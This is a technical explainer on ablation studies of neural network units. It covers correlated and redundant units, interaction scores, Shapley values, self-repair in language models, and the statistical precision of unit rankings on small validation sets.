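
Li and Janson point out that ablation creates combinations of values that training almost never produced, and this applies most strongly to correlated units. The identical units in the first network only had the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but zeroing P, or setting it to its average, which is also 0, creates (0, 1) and (0, −1).

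One can calculate how badly P's new value fits Q's for two units whose activations follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of $\rho$. If Q has the value $x$, P is normally close to $\rho x$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Setting P to its mean therefore puts it

$$\frac{|\rho x|}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

standard deviations away from where the network would expect it. For a correlation of 0.95 and $x = 2$, that is about six standard deviations, although 0 is P's most common value.

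If P and Q feed the output directly, the strange combination of an active P and a zeroed Q does no further harm. If they are in an earlier layer, it can turn on a later unit that was never active before. Suppose a later unit computes $\text{ReLU}(P - Q)$. Because P and Q are identical, this unit always output 0 during training, so its outgoing weight never affected the loss and gradient descent left that weight at its random starting value. Zeroing Q turns the unit on for half of the examples, which makes Q's score depend on this untrained weight.

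In the capped network, mean ablation raises P's score from 0 to 0.241. This apparent improvement comes entirely from negative examples, where P was inactive and setting it to its mean of 0.5 raises the logit from −4 to 0.

### The interaction score

To find out whether two units share work, one has to ablate them together. Let $D(u,v)$ be the mean absolute probability change with both $u$ and $v$ at zero. The interaction score is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

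$$I(u,v) = D(u,v) - D(u) - D(v)$$

A positive score means that ablating the pair has a larger effect than the single scores suggest, which indicates redundancy. Gong and colleagues apply the same difference to whole lists of logits and extend it to larger sets by subtracting the effects of all smaller subsets in turn.

A negative score has two common causes. If the two units oppose each other, ablating both has a smaller effect than the larger of the two single ablations. If the units matter only together, ablating both has about the same effect as ablating either one. Since the score is negative in both cases, it helps to print all three effects to distinguish them.

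When units feed the output directly, their contributions to the logit add up, so the signed change in the logit has an interaction of exactly zero on every example. The interaction in the score comes entirely from the measurement, through the sigmoid's curve and the absolute value. The score still describes real changes in probability, but a positive interaction between two such units is no evidence that either one affects the other.

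### Shapley values

An interaction score belongs to a pair, and a ranking needs one number per unit. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members, gives such a number. One removes the units one after another in some order, notes how much the total change grows when unit $u$ goes, and averages this over all possible orders. With $n$ units, and $D(G)$ for the change when every unit in the set $G$ is at zero,

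$$\phi_u = \sum_{G \not\ni u} \frac{|G|!\,(n-|G|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[D(G \cup \{u\}) - D(G)\big]$$

For two units there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(P) + D(P,Q) - D(Q)\big]$$

The values always add up to the effect of removing everything. For the four pairs so far:

| Pair | Without P | Without Q | Without both | Interaction | Shapley value of P | Shapley value of Q |
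|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared work (2 and 2) | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.482 | 0.280 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Opposed work (10 and −8) | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.381 | −0.619 | 0.571 | −0.190 |
| Capped backup | 0 | 0 | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Only together | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.482 | −0.482 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

The Shapley values correct the underestimates in the shared and capped pairs, but they are the same for three quite different pairs, so a reader can't tell from the last two columns alone whether the network would still work without P.

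Q's share is −0.190, even though an absolute change can't be negative, because it averages Q's effect over both removal orders. Removing Q first adds 0.119 to the change. Removing P first drops the probability of the original class to almost 0, and removing Q then brings it back to 0.5, which reduces the change by 0.500. These two effects average to −0.190. A negative share therefore means that removing the unit undoes more change than it causes, on average over the orders. It doesn't mean that the unit harms accuracy. P's share of 0.571 also can't be read as a portion of the total, which is only 0.381.

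Shapley values also don't solve the problem of arbitrary splits. With weights of 3 and 1 instead of 2 and 2, P gets 0.352 and Q gets 0.130, although the network's function is the same.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the idea to image networks. They measured accuracy instead of the change in probability, and replaced a removed filter's output with its mean instead of zero. They chose the Shapley value because it is the only way to divide the total so that a unit that never makes a difference gets 0, two units that are interchangeable in every subset get the same value, and the values for a sum of two performance measures are the sums of the separate values. In their setting, a negative value marks a filter that lowers performance. For a network that predicted gender from photographs, they computed values for accuracy on a more balanced set of faces. Zeroing the filters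 with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7 to 81.9 percent.

For Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing twenty lowered it to 8 percent. Removing twenty random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou also compared their ranking with one from single ablations on four classes. Removing the top filters by Shapley value impaired recognition of the class more than removing the top filters by single ablation. This is a fair test for someone who wants to remove several units at once, but it is less relevant to what one unit does in the intact network.

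The drawback is that an exact calculation has to test every subset, which for 30 units means about a billion runs of the validation set, while single ablation needs only one run per unit. Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders instead. In a network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. They reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters by sampling further only where it was still unclear whether a filter belonged in the top 100. They reduced the computation by about another factor of ten by ending each order once they had removed so many filters that the network no longer worked.

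### Redundancy in trained networks

The pairs above are constructed, and real units are rarely identical. Amjad and colleagues looked for redundancy in small networks that recognize digits, clothes and photographed objects. They trained 35 to 50 copies of each network from different random starts. They had noticed that removing a single neuron often has almost no effect, so they ranked the neurons in each layer by how informative their activations were about the class, then zeroed them cumulatively in that order.

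In the clothing networks trained with weight decay, zeroing the 50 lowest-ranked of the 100 neurons in the second hidden layer barely affected accuracy. These neurons were active and informative, so Amjad and colleagues concluded that many of them were redundant. In the object networks, 100 of the informative neurons in the 500-neuron fourth hidden layer were enough for full accuracy, yet the network lost its ability to classify only after about 250 were removed. For most of those 250, ablating one alone would presumably have little measurable effect.

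In the first hidden layer of the object networks, by contrast, neurons varied a lot but individually carried little information about the class, and removing them in order of rank had almost the same effect as removing them at random. Amjad and colleagues suspect that these neurons are informative only jointly, like the pair that matters only together. They inferred both redundancy and joint information from the pattern of results, without measuring either directly.

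Redundancy can also distort comparisons between layers, as it did in their networks. Neurons in later layers carried more information about the class but were more redundant. When neurons from all layers were ranked together, removing the least informative first did more damage than removing neurons at random, because nearly all the early removals were from the first layer, which every later layer depended on. Within each layer, the more informative neurons tended to matter more.

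### Compensation by later layers

In deeper networks, later layers can partly compensate for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They ran it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a certain player is known for, and applied resample ablation to one attention layer at a time. A later attention layer often raised the original answer's logit more than it had before the ablation, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. For ablations at the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

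Researchers had suspected that dropout trains networks to cope with missing parts, but this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conclude that important components may even be more robust to ablation than others.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation, which they call self-repair, when ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, later layers might restore most of the loss on one token and none on the next, or overshoot so that the model did better without the head. Part of the effect came from the normalization step before the output, which rescales the logits when a head is ablated. For one head in a small model, zeroing increased this rescaling on every token examined, while mean ablation increased it on 99 percent of tokens and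 resampling on 91 percent. So changing the replacement value doesn't remove this kind of compensation.

Another part came from a small number of neurons that counteract earlier components. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also stops the subtraction, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. When the opposing unit takes its input from the removed one, as it does here, the score is lower than the removed unit's own contribution. In the pair with weights of 10 and −8, by contrast, P's score is too high because Q stays active after P is removed.

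Rushing and Nanda think the most important components usually remain visible in the ranking, because importance is so unevenly distributed that even losing a large fraction of it rarely moves one of them down among the rest. But components near the cut-off can be wrongly included or excluded.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of this opposition is present before any ablation. The researchers compared what successive layers add to an intact language model's hidden state. In five of seven model families, neighboring layers partly canceled each other. The cosine similarity between their outputs averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean opposite directions and 0 no relation. Unrelated vectors with this many dimensions almost never go below −0.1. The pattern was absent early in training and grew as training went on. When the researchers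 doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed the output, the opposition disappeared or even turned into support. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not have the pattern. The study measured whole layers, so the result may not carry over to single units.

Ahmad and colleagues tested single neurons and similar small components. In four language models, they found the one or two neurons that carry just over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They then lowered the dose of this signal step by step and measured how much each of 81 later components helped or hindered the verdict. If compensation were an emergency response, a component should stay at its usual level until the signal is lost and then switch on. Instead, 68 of the 81 followed a straight line,

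$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

where $E$ is the component's support for the verdict, $\lambda$ is the dose (1 in the intact model) and $a$ and $\gamma$ are constants. For 52 of them $\gamma$ was negative, so the stronger the signal, the more they worked against it. Removing the signal just releases this standing opposition. Ahmad and colleagues had selected the components for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of 52 in 81 says little about a model as a whole.

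Gong and colleagues still speak of dormant backups, and their example shows how much a single-unit ranking can miss. When GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name, three attention heads normally supply it. Removing all three lowers the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

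Their remedy is to measure the effect of each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed. The heads whose effect grows most are the likely backups. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for single ablation and 50 percent for chance. When the researchers instead removed three other heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent, so the method depends on choosing the right heads to remove. It detects any growth in a head's effect, whether the head was idle before or, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, working against the others.

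A network with a single hidden layer can't compensate in this way, because its units don't feed into one another. Their effects on the output can still overlap or cancel.

### What statisticians do with correlated variables

Correlated inputs cause the same difficulty in statistics, where two standard measures of variable importance handle it differently. Permutation importance shuffles one variable among the examples and keeps the fitted model, so it is resample ablation applied to an input. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) drops the variable and refits the model.

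A linear model shows the difference. Let the outcome be $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ plus noise, where both variables have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the average squared error by $2\beta_1^2$, whatever the correlation. If one refits the model without $x_1$, then $x_2$ takes over the part of $x_1$ that it can predict, and the error rises only by

$$\beta_1^2(1-\rho^2)$$

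With a correlation of 0.95, the LOCO score is about a twentieth of the permutation score. Permutation importance depends on how the model happens to split the coefficients between two similar variables. LOCO can score both near zero, even though removing both would make the model's predictions worse.

A test based on LOCO removes a hidden unit, refits the outgoing weights of the remaining units and measures the remaining change. When P is removed, refitting changes Q's weight from 2 to 4 in the shared pair and from −8 to 2 in the opposed pair. In both cases the output is exactly the same as before, and P's score is 0 for every possible split. Amjad and colleagues similarly note that when neurons have identical outputs, either can replace the other once the outgoing weights have changed.

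For units in the last hidden layer, the refit takes little compute because it is a small regression on stored activations. It measures how replaceable a unit is, which is the right thing to measure for a developer who will retrain after pruning.

### Checking a ranking for correlated units

The activations stored in the baseline pass are enough for a correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between every two units in a layer. For units that feed the output directly, it is more informative to compare contributions, because these include the sign and size of the outgoing weights. If $c_P$ and $c_Q$ are the contributions of P and Q, the average squared change in the logit without both is

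$$\mathbb{E}[(c_P + c_Q)^2] = \mathbb{E}[c_P^2] + \mathbb{E}[c_Q^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[c_P c_Q]$$

The last term is positive when the two units share work and negative when their work is opposed. The three terms are 4, 4 and 8 in the shared pair, and 100, 64 and −160 in the opposed pair. Computing the last term for all pairs requires no further runs of the network.

Checking for correlation finds only some of the problems. A dormant backup always has an activation of 0, so its correlation with any other unit is undefined, and the two units that matter only together have a correlation of 0. To look for backups, one can borrow Gong and colleagues' method of holding the top-ranked unit at zero, repeating the whole ranking, and checking which units' scores have grown. Each unit held at zero requires another full set of runs.

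The next step is to cluster the units, for example by joining those whose activations have an absolute correlation above 0.9. The absolute value matters because strongly negatively correlated units also carry the same information. The threshold is a matter of judgment. Even at a correlation of 0.9, 19 percent of one unit's variance is independent of the other, so it is worth checking that the clusters don't change much for thresholds between 0.8 and 0.95.

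One then zeroes each whole cluster and prints its score beside its members' scores. For identical units, the group score doesn't depend on how they split the weight, so it would show the combined effect of the ten units that each scored 0.009. Ablating pairs is a useful start. Meyes and colleagues found pairs in their digit network whose joint ablation did more damage than the two single ablations added together. But larger groups can have effects that don't show up in any pair.

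Removing more units usually does more damage whatever they do, so a large group score needs to be compared with a control. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built one for image networks with two types of block. Removing a single block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points, depending on network size. Removing all blocks of one type lowered it by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of their individual effects. For the control, they disturbed the same blocks by the same amount but shuffled the disturbance among each block's output values, so that it no longer matched what the block had computed.

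The shuffled disturbances added up to much less than the real ablations when they covered all blocks of a type, which suggests that those blocks shared work. For two neighboring blocks, a version of the control that kept the disturbances aligned reproduced most of the extra damage. A positive interaction between two components can therefore come largely from the size of the disturbance. For clusters of hidden units, a simpler control is to zero several random groups of the same size from the same layer, preferably groups whose individual scores sum to about the cluster's total.

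## What changes when the network or the validation set is small?

A unit in a small network usually supplies a larger share of the logit than a unit in a large one, so zeroing it is a bigger intervention and many units can look essential. A small validation set makes the scores less precise, so two units can swap ranks depending on which examples the set contains.

### Each unit's share of the logit

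Suppose $n$ units feed a single logit, and their contributions vary independently and by equal amounts from example to example. If the contributions follow normal distributions centered on zero, removing any one unit flips a share of the predictions equal to

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| Number of units | 4 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate for each unit | 16.7% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% | 1.0% |

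Ablating any unit in the four-unit network changes a sixth of the predictions, even though no unit here matters more than any other. A flip rate of 7 percent is ordinary in a layer of 20 units but would be unusually high in a layer of 1,000. If the units differ, a unit that accounts for a fraction $f$ of the logit's variance has a flip rate of $\arcsin(\sqrt{f})/\pi$. An accurate classifier usually has fewer logits near zero than a normal distribution would give, so its flip rates tend to be lower.

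Experiments on larger networks are consistent with this. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), most single neurons in deep networks have little effect on accuracy. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) removed random groups of units from single layers of three networks. Removing smaller shares of a layer, starting at 10 percent, changed accuracy so little that the paper then reports only the results for removing 50 percent.

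### A network with 30 hidden units

The digit network of Meyes and colleagues was much more fragile, although one first-layer unit is only 5 percent of its layer. Results for five of the 20 first-layer units show how much they differed:

| Unit removed | Loss of accuracy (points) | Where the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Over 80 points each on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, and around 30 on 6 and 8 |
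| 3 | 25.4 | Many digits, with a gain of 5.7 points on the digit 5 |
| 20 | 14.6 | Parts of the digits 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mostly the digit 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | No large loss on any digit |

A loss of 44.5 points means at least 4,450 class flips among the 10,000 test images. But units 11, 13 and 18 had effects similar to that of unit 6, so even in this small network four of the 20 units did very little. The incoming weights of these four had hardly moved from their random starting distribution during training.

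Units 12 and 19 were partly redundant. When Meyes and colleagues removed both, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s that it had still recognized when only one unit was missing. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, more than the sum of the gains from removing them separately (3.14 and 0.45 points).

In a small network, where single units can have large effects, ablating two units together can also lower accuracy by less than the sum of their single effects, even if the units don't interact. Accuracy on ten digits can fall from 94.6 percent to about 10 percent, the level of guessing, so two units that each lower it by 44.5 points couldn't lower it by 89 together. The code of candle-mi, an open-source interpretability library, tests all pairs of units, and its comments call this a ceiling effect.

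### Layers of five neurons

In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) trained ten copies of an even smaller network, a digit classifier in which three of the five hidden layers had only five neurons each. They zeroed every neuron in those three layers, one at a time. The intact networks classified about 95.5 percent of test images correctly. Removing one neuron lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 16.9 percent on average, depending on the layer.

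They compared this damage with several measures that need no ablation. Their own measure, vulnerability, is the share of a layer's information about the digit that disappears if one neuron's value is unknown:

$$v_i = \frac{I(X_i; Y \mid X_{-i})}{I(X; Y)}$$

Here $Y$ is the digit, $X$ is the whole layer, $X_i$ is the neuron and $X_{-i}$ is the rest of the layer. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the loss of accuracy, over the 50 neurons in each layer:

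| Measure | First five-neuron layer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| First-order estimate | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Only vulnerability had a statistically significant correlation in every layer. The first-order estimate, the average size of activation times slope, did surprisingly badly. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) reports rank correlations above 0.93 between its best first-order estimate and the measured effect of removing a filter in three much larger image networks. One likely reason for the difference is that a slope predicts small changes well, but zeroing one of five saturated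 tanh neurons is a large change. The studies also differ in other ways, such as one using accuracy and the other loss, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. For a small network, ablation is so fast that there is little reason to estimate its result.

Gutknecht and colleagues prove that the rise in loss from an ablation has two parts. The first is the neuron's vulnerability, the information that only it carried, and the second is the later layers' failure to make the best use of what remains. Retraining the later layers could not bring the rise below the first part, which is the same whether the neuron's output is replaced with zero, its mean or a randomly drawn value. The second part exists because the later layers' weights stay fixed, and it can be the larger of the two. A neuron with no vulnerability can therefore still rank high by ablation.

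A small layer doesn't have to be fragile, however. Gutknecht and colleagues trained further networks while silencing one randomly chosen neuron of a five-neuron layer on every pass. Zeroing a neuron of that layer after training lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percent on average, and the intact networks were about as accurate as those trained the ordinary way. Five neurons had more than enough capacity for the necessary information, but ordinary training had not spread it so that the layer could lose one. If every unit of a small network looks essential, the training method may be as much the reason as the network's size.

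### One unit that silences another

Removing a unit can also switch off other units, and in a very small network researchers can sometimes work out exactly which ones. *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026. One of them, with 432 parameters, reads ten numbers in a row and gives the position of the second-largest with 95.3 percent accuracy. It is a recurrent network, so the same 16 hidden units update after each number, using their previous values.

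ARC's researchers found that units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. After rescaling, and with $x$ as the latest number, their updates are approximately

$$h_2 \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4)$$

$$h_4 \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(x - h_2 - h_4)$$

Units 2 and 4 both start at 0. Unit 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, or 0 if none of those was positive. Unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that value.

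The effect of zeroing either unit follows from these equations. This is a derivation from approximate weights, with no measured ablation behind it. If unit 4 is 0 at every step, unit 2 only ever receives its own previous value, which started at 0, so it stays at 0 as well. If unit 2 is 0 at every step, unit 4 remains active but compares each number with its own last value instead of the record. The sequence 1, 0.5, 0.8 shows both cases:

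| | After 1 | After 0.5 | After 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2, intact network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 4, intact network | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2, with unit 4 at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 4, with unit 2 at zero | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The score for unit 4 therefore includes the loss of unit 2. Zeroing both units gives the same output as zeroing unit 4 alone, so their interaction score is $-D(2)$.

Setting unit 4 to zero also changes units 1, 6 and 7, which take their input mainly from units 2 and 4, each other and the latest number. In the intact network, these three units track different quantities, such as the largest number when one position is left out. With unit 4 at zero, the published weights reduce all three to $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, so they become identical. In total, the ablation changes five of the 16 units, but the ranking attributes the whole effect to unit 4.

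In a recurrent network, zeroing unit 4 only at the last step removes its direct effect on the logits but leaves unit 2 and the others unchanged. The difference between this score and the score from zeroing it at every step gives some indication of how much of unit 4's importance comes through other units. A report should state which version it used, since the two can rank units differently.

### Ties after ablation

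Zeroing a unit in a very small ReLU network can leave two classes with exactly the same logit, and the class-flip count then depends on how the software breaks ties. This can happen in another network from ARC's post, which ARC built by hand with two hidden units to give the position of the smaller of two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The units' final activations are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. The logit for the first position is the first activation minus the second, and the logit for the second position is the negative of that, so the network is always right.

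The two units are mirror images, so they must have the same mean absolute probability change when the numbers come from a standard normal distribution. But zeroing either one throughout leaves both logits at exactly 0 on five eighths of the inputs, and many software libraries choose the first class in a tie. Under that rule, zeroing the first unit flips 12.5 percent of predictions and zeroing the second flips 50 percent. This difference comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule, and counting ties separately or as half a flip each avoids it.

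### Ablating every subset

In a small network, one can test every combination of units. Ten units have 1,024 subsets and 20 have 1,048,576. If the units feed the output directly, the logit for any subset can be calculated from the stored contributions. If the subsets are ordered so that each differs from the last by one unit, each new logit takes a single addition or subtraction. For 20 units and 1,000 examples, that is about a billion steps, which a laptop can do quickly. For the first layer of the digit network, each subset also needs a pass through the later layers. This takes a manageable total of about 3 trillion multiplications for 10,000 images.

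A table of ablation results for every subset of units gives exact Shapley values without sampling. It also shows the smallest group of units that preserves, say, 95 percent of the predictions, and whether a unit that seems useless when ablated alone becomes important when certain others are missing.

In an experiment posted on an online forum, a PhD student trained a network with 20 ReLU units to decide whether a point lies inside a circle, then removed random sets of units 3,000 times. The intact network had a loss of 0.117, and removing unit 14 alone raised it only to 0.119. When each unit had a 75, 50 or 25 percent chance of being kept, the average loss rose to 0.58, 0.88 and 1.03 respectively. With about half its units left, the network did worse on average than one that gave both classes a probability of 0.5 on every point, which would have a loss of 0.69.

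The network's layout explains how this can happen. Four units pushed every point toward "inside", while each of the others marked the area on one side as "outside". If removing random units upsets that balance, the network gives the wrong class a high probability. The student also found that when a set of units did well alone, the remaining units tended to do well alone too, and suspected that balance was the reason. So a unit's effect depended heavily on which others were still present.

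Single removals may still be enough to choose a few units to remove, if the ranking is repeated after each removal. Molchanov and colleagues tested this in 2019 on the 16-filter first layer of a small image network. They computed the loss for every combination of removed filters and compared the best combination of each size with a greedy search, which removes the least harmful filter and then ranks the rest again. Averaged over 30 training seeds, the exhaustive search was not significantly better when only a few filters were removed.

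Testing every subset of units doesn't explain the network, though. ARC's network has 16 units and so only 65,536 subsets, and candle-mi has code to zero each unit and each of the 120 pairs. After substantial work on the network's 432 parameters, ARC's researchers still don't consider it fully understood.

### Other training runs

Networks usually start from random weights, determined by a number called the seed. Training the same design with another seed gives a different network, and its ranking may differ too. A developer who wants to know which units matter in one deployed classifier needs only that classifier's ranking, but someone making a claim about the design or the task, such as "this task depends on one unit", needs rankings from several seeds.

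Unit numbers don't correspond across networks trained from different seeds, so it would make no sense to average the scores of unit 12 from each network. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 20 units has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such arrangements, and nothing in training favors one over another.

Comparisons across seeds can instead use the highest score, the median, and the number of units above some threshold. Sukumaran (2025) searched eight LSTMs (recurrent language models) for single units that grammatical gender agreement depends on. Removing such a unit could reduce performance by over 40 percent in some constructions. Each model had between one and five of these units, so a count from a single model could easily have been wrong for the others.

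Relationships between measurements can also be compared across networks. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more digit networks and checked all 400 first-layer units. In almost every network, units whose incoming weights had changed more from their starting distribution generally mattered more, but the digits that depended on a few units varied between networks. In all ten runs by Gutknecht and colleagues, the two deeper five-neuron layers repeated information across neurons more than the first layer did, but which of those two repeated it more changed between runs.

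Comparing individual units between two networks requires matching them by what they do. The simplest way is to run both networks on the same validation set, record the signed change in probability on every example when each unit is ablated, and pair the units whose changes correlate most strongly. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) used a similar method on a network that turns images into a robot's actions, matching groups of neighboring neurons across five trials by how their removal shifted the output. Every cluster of matching groups included one from at least four trials, and half included one from all five.

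Some units will have no counterpart, because one network may use two units for what another does with one. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations into simpler features, have a comparable problem. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that many features recurred across autoencoders trained with different seeds, but a substantial minority did not, and longer training didn't fix this. According to the paper, a feature can have a plausible explanation and still not recur. The same could be true of a high-ranking unit that someone has interpreted.

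### How precise is the mean change?

The mean absolute probability change is an average, so its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of $|p_i - q_{u,i}|$ over the $N$ examples. A unit that changes one probability in ten by 0.5 and the rest not at all has a standard error of 0.015 with 100 examples, nearly a third of its score, and 0.005 with 1,000. A unit with the same score that changes every probability equally has no sampling error at all. Units that act rarely but strongly are thus the hardest to rank with a small set.

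A comparison of two units should use the difference between their changes on each example, because both units were tested on the same data. Suppose two units' scores differ by 0.01, and each unit's changes have a standard deviation of 0.1 across 300 examples. If one ignores the pairing, the difference is 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If the two units' changes have a correlation of 0.8 across examples, the paired difference is 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that the scores differ.

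Large effects can be detected with fewer examples, which partly makes up for the fragility of small networks. On 300 images, removing unit 12 of the digit network would reduce the number of correct answers by about 134, and removing unit 6 would reduce it by about four. The first effect would be obvious even in a set that small. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) similarly reports that zeroing single weights in large networks changed accuracy by amounts close to noise, so it describes its ranking as most reliable for small networks.

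### Intervals for ranks

A standard error describes one score, while a ranking depends on all of them together. The bootstrap gives an interval for each rank:

1. Draw $N$ examples at random from the validation set, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute every unit's score on this sample from the stored changes, and rank the units.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
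4. For each unit, report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of its ranks.

All units must share the same sample in each round, which preserves the pairing. The network doesn't have to run again.

With only four examples, the bootstrap for the three-unit network can be worked out exactly. C changes the probability more than A does only on examples 3 and 4, and it overtakes A only if all four draws come from those two, which has a probability of 1 in 16. B never overtakes C, so the order A, C, B appears in 94 percent of samples. This figure assumes that the four examples represent all possible inputs, so it doesn't account for kinds of input that the set doesn't contain.

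The top score in a ranking also tends to be too high. If 20 units had the same true effect and independent sampling errors, the highest score would on average be about 1.9 standard errors above that effect. A simple precaution is to rank the units on one half of the validation set and report their scores on the other half.

Splitting the set also provides a quick check of the whole ranking. If the scores from the two halves have a correlation of $r$, the scores from the full set should have a correlation of about $2r/(1+r)$ with those from another set of the same size. More generally, if scores from single examples correlate at $r$, averages over two separate sets of $k$ examples correlate at

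$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, and it shows that averaging over many examples can make a measure reliable even if it is nearly useless on one. With $r = 0.1$, the reliability is 0.53 for ten examples and 0.92 for 100. With $r = 0.01$, it is only 0.50 for 100 examples.

Neuron rankings can correlate very weakly from one text to another. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used gradients, not ablation, to rank the neurons in one layer of each of two language models by their estimated role in making the model repeat itself endlessly. It used six repetitive texts per model. Between texts from different prompts, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.007 in one model and 0.138 in the other. Between texts from the same prompt, the correlations were 0.056 and 0.122. The researchers therefore used the rankings only to suggest candidates,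 and tested neurons directly to choose which ones to edit.

### Testing class flips

Class-flip counts are unreliable when they are small. To compare two units, one looks only at the examples that exactly one of them flips. If the units have the same true flip rate, either unit is equally likely to be the one that flips each of these examples.

If one unit flips 12 examples and another flips 18, with no example in both groups, there is hardly any reason to rank the second unit higher, because 30 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly with probability about 0.36. For a split of 9 to 21, this two-sided p-value would be 0.04. With the original proportions, the validation set would have to be about four times as large to reach that level.

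The p-value also depends on how many flipped examples the two units share. If they share ten, the first unit alone flips two examples and the second alone flips eight. The p-value is then 0.11, although the totals are still 12 and 18, so it is worth storing which examples flipped as well as how many.

Testing every pair of units can also produce false differences. Twenty units form 190 pairs, so a 5 percent threshold would produce up to nine or ten false differences on average even if all the units were equal. Rank intervals or a stricter threshold are safer for comparing a whole list.

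A count of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true flip rate is $r$, the chance of no flips in $N$ independent examples is $(1-r)^N$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data, which for large $N$ is about

$$r \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Zero flips in 300 examples is still consistent with a flip rate of about 1 percent, or 10,000 changed decisions in a million. Unit A's zero flips in four examples are consistent with a rate of up to 53 percent. The bootstrap does not show this uncertainty, because a unit with no flips in the original set has none in any resample. By the same calculation, a pattern that appears in five out of five training runs with different seeds could still be absent from up to 45 percent of all such runs.

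### Which examples to use

The precision of a flip count depends mostly on how many examples are near the decision boundary. If 4 percent of a 300-example set have probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, a unit with modest effects can flip hardly any examples beyond those 12. Adding uncertain examples makes units easier to tell apart, but the flip rate then no longer describes ordinary data unless one weights the examples to restore their usual share.

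Rare classes cause a similar shortage. In a 300-example set with 10 percent positives, the average for the positive class comes from only 30 examples. Suppose a unit's changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 on positive examples and 0.02 on negative ones. Using 150 examples of each class and weighting the two averages by 0.1 and 0.9 cuts the standard error of $D(u)$ from 0.0056 to 0.0029, about as much as making the original set four times as large would.

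A validation set is also effectively smaller when its examples are related. Ten frames from one video, or ten sentences from one document, add less information than ten unrelated examples, so the formulas above would make the scores look too precise. In that case the bootstrap should resample whole videos or documents.

When the validation set is very small, an alternative is the training set, which is often many times larger. For large image networks, it can give much the same ranking. In a 2019 paper, Molchanov and colleagues measured filter importance by the squared change in loss on training images, then repeated the measurement on test images. The two sets of results had a correlation of 95.67 percent, and the choice of data didn't change the order of the methods they were comparing.

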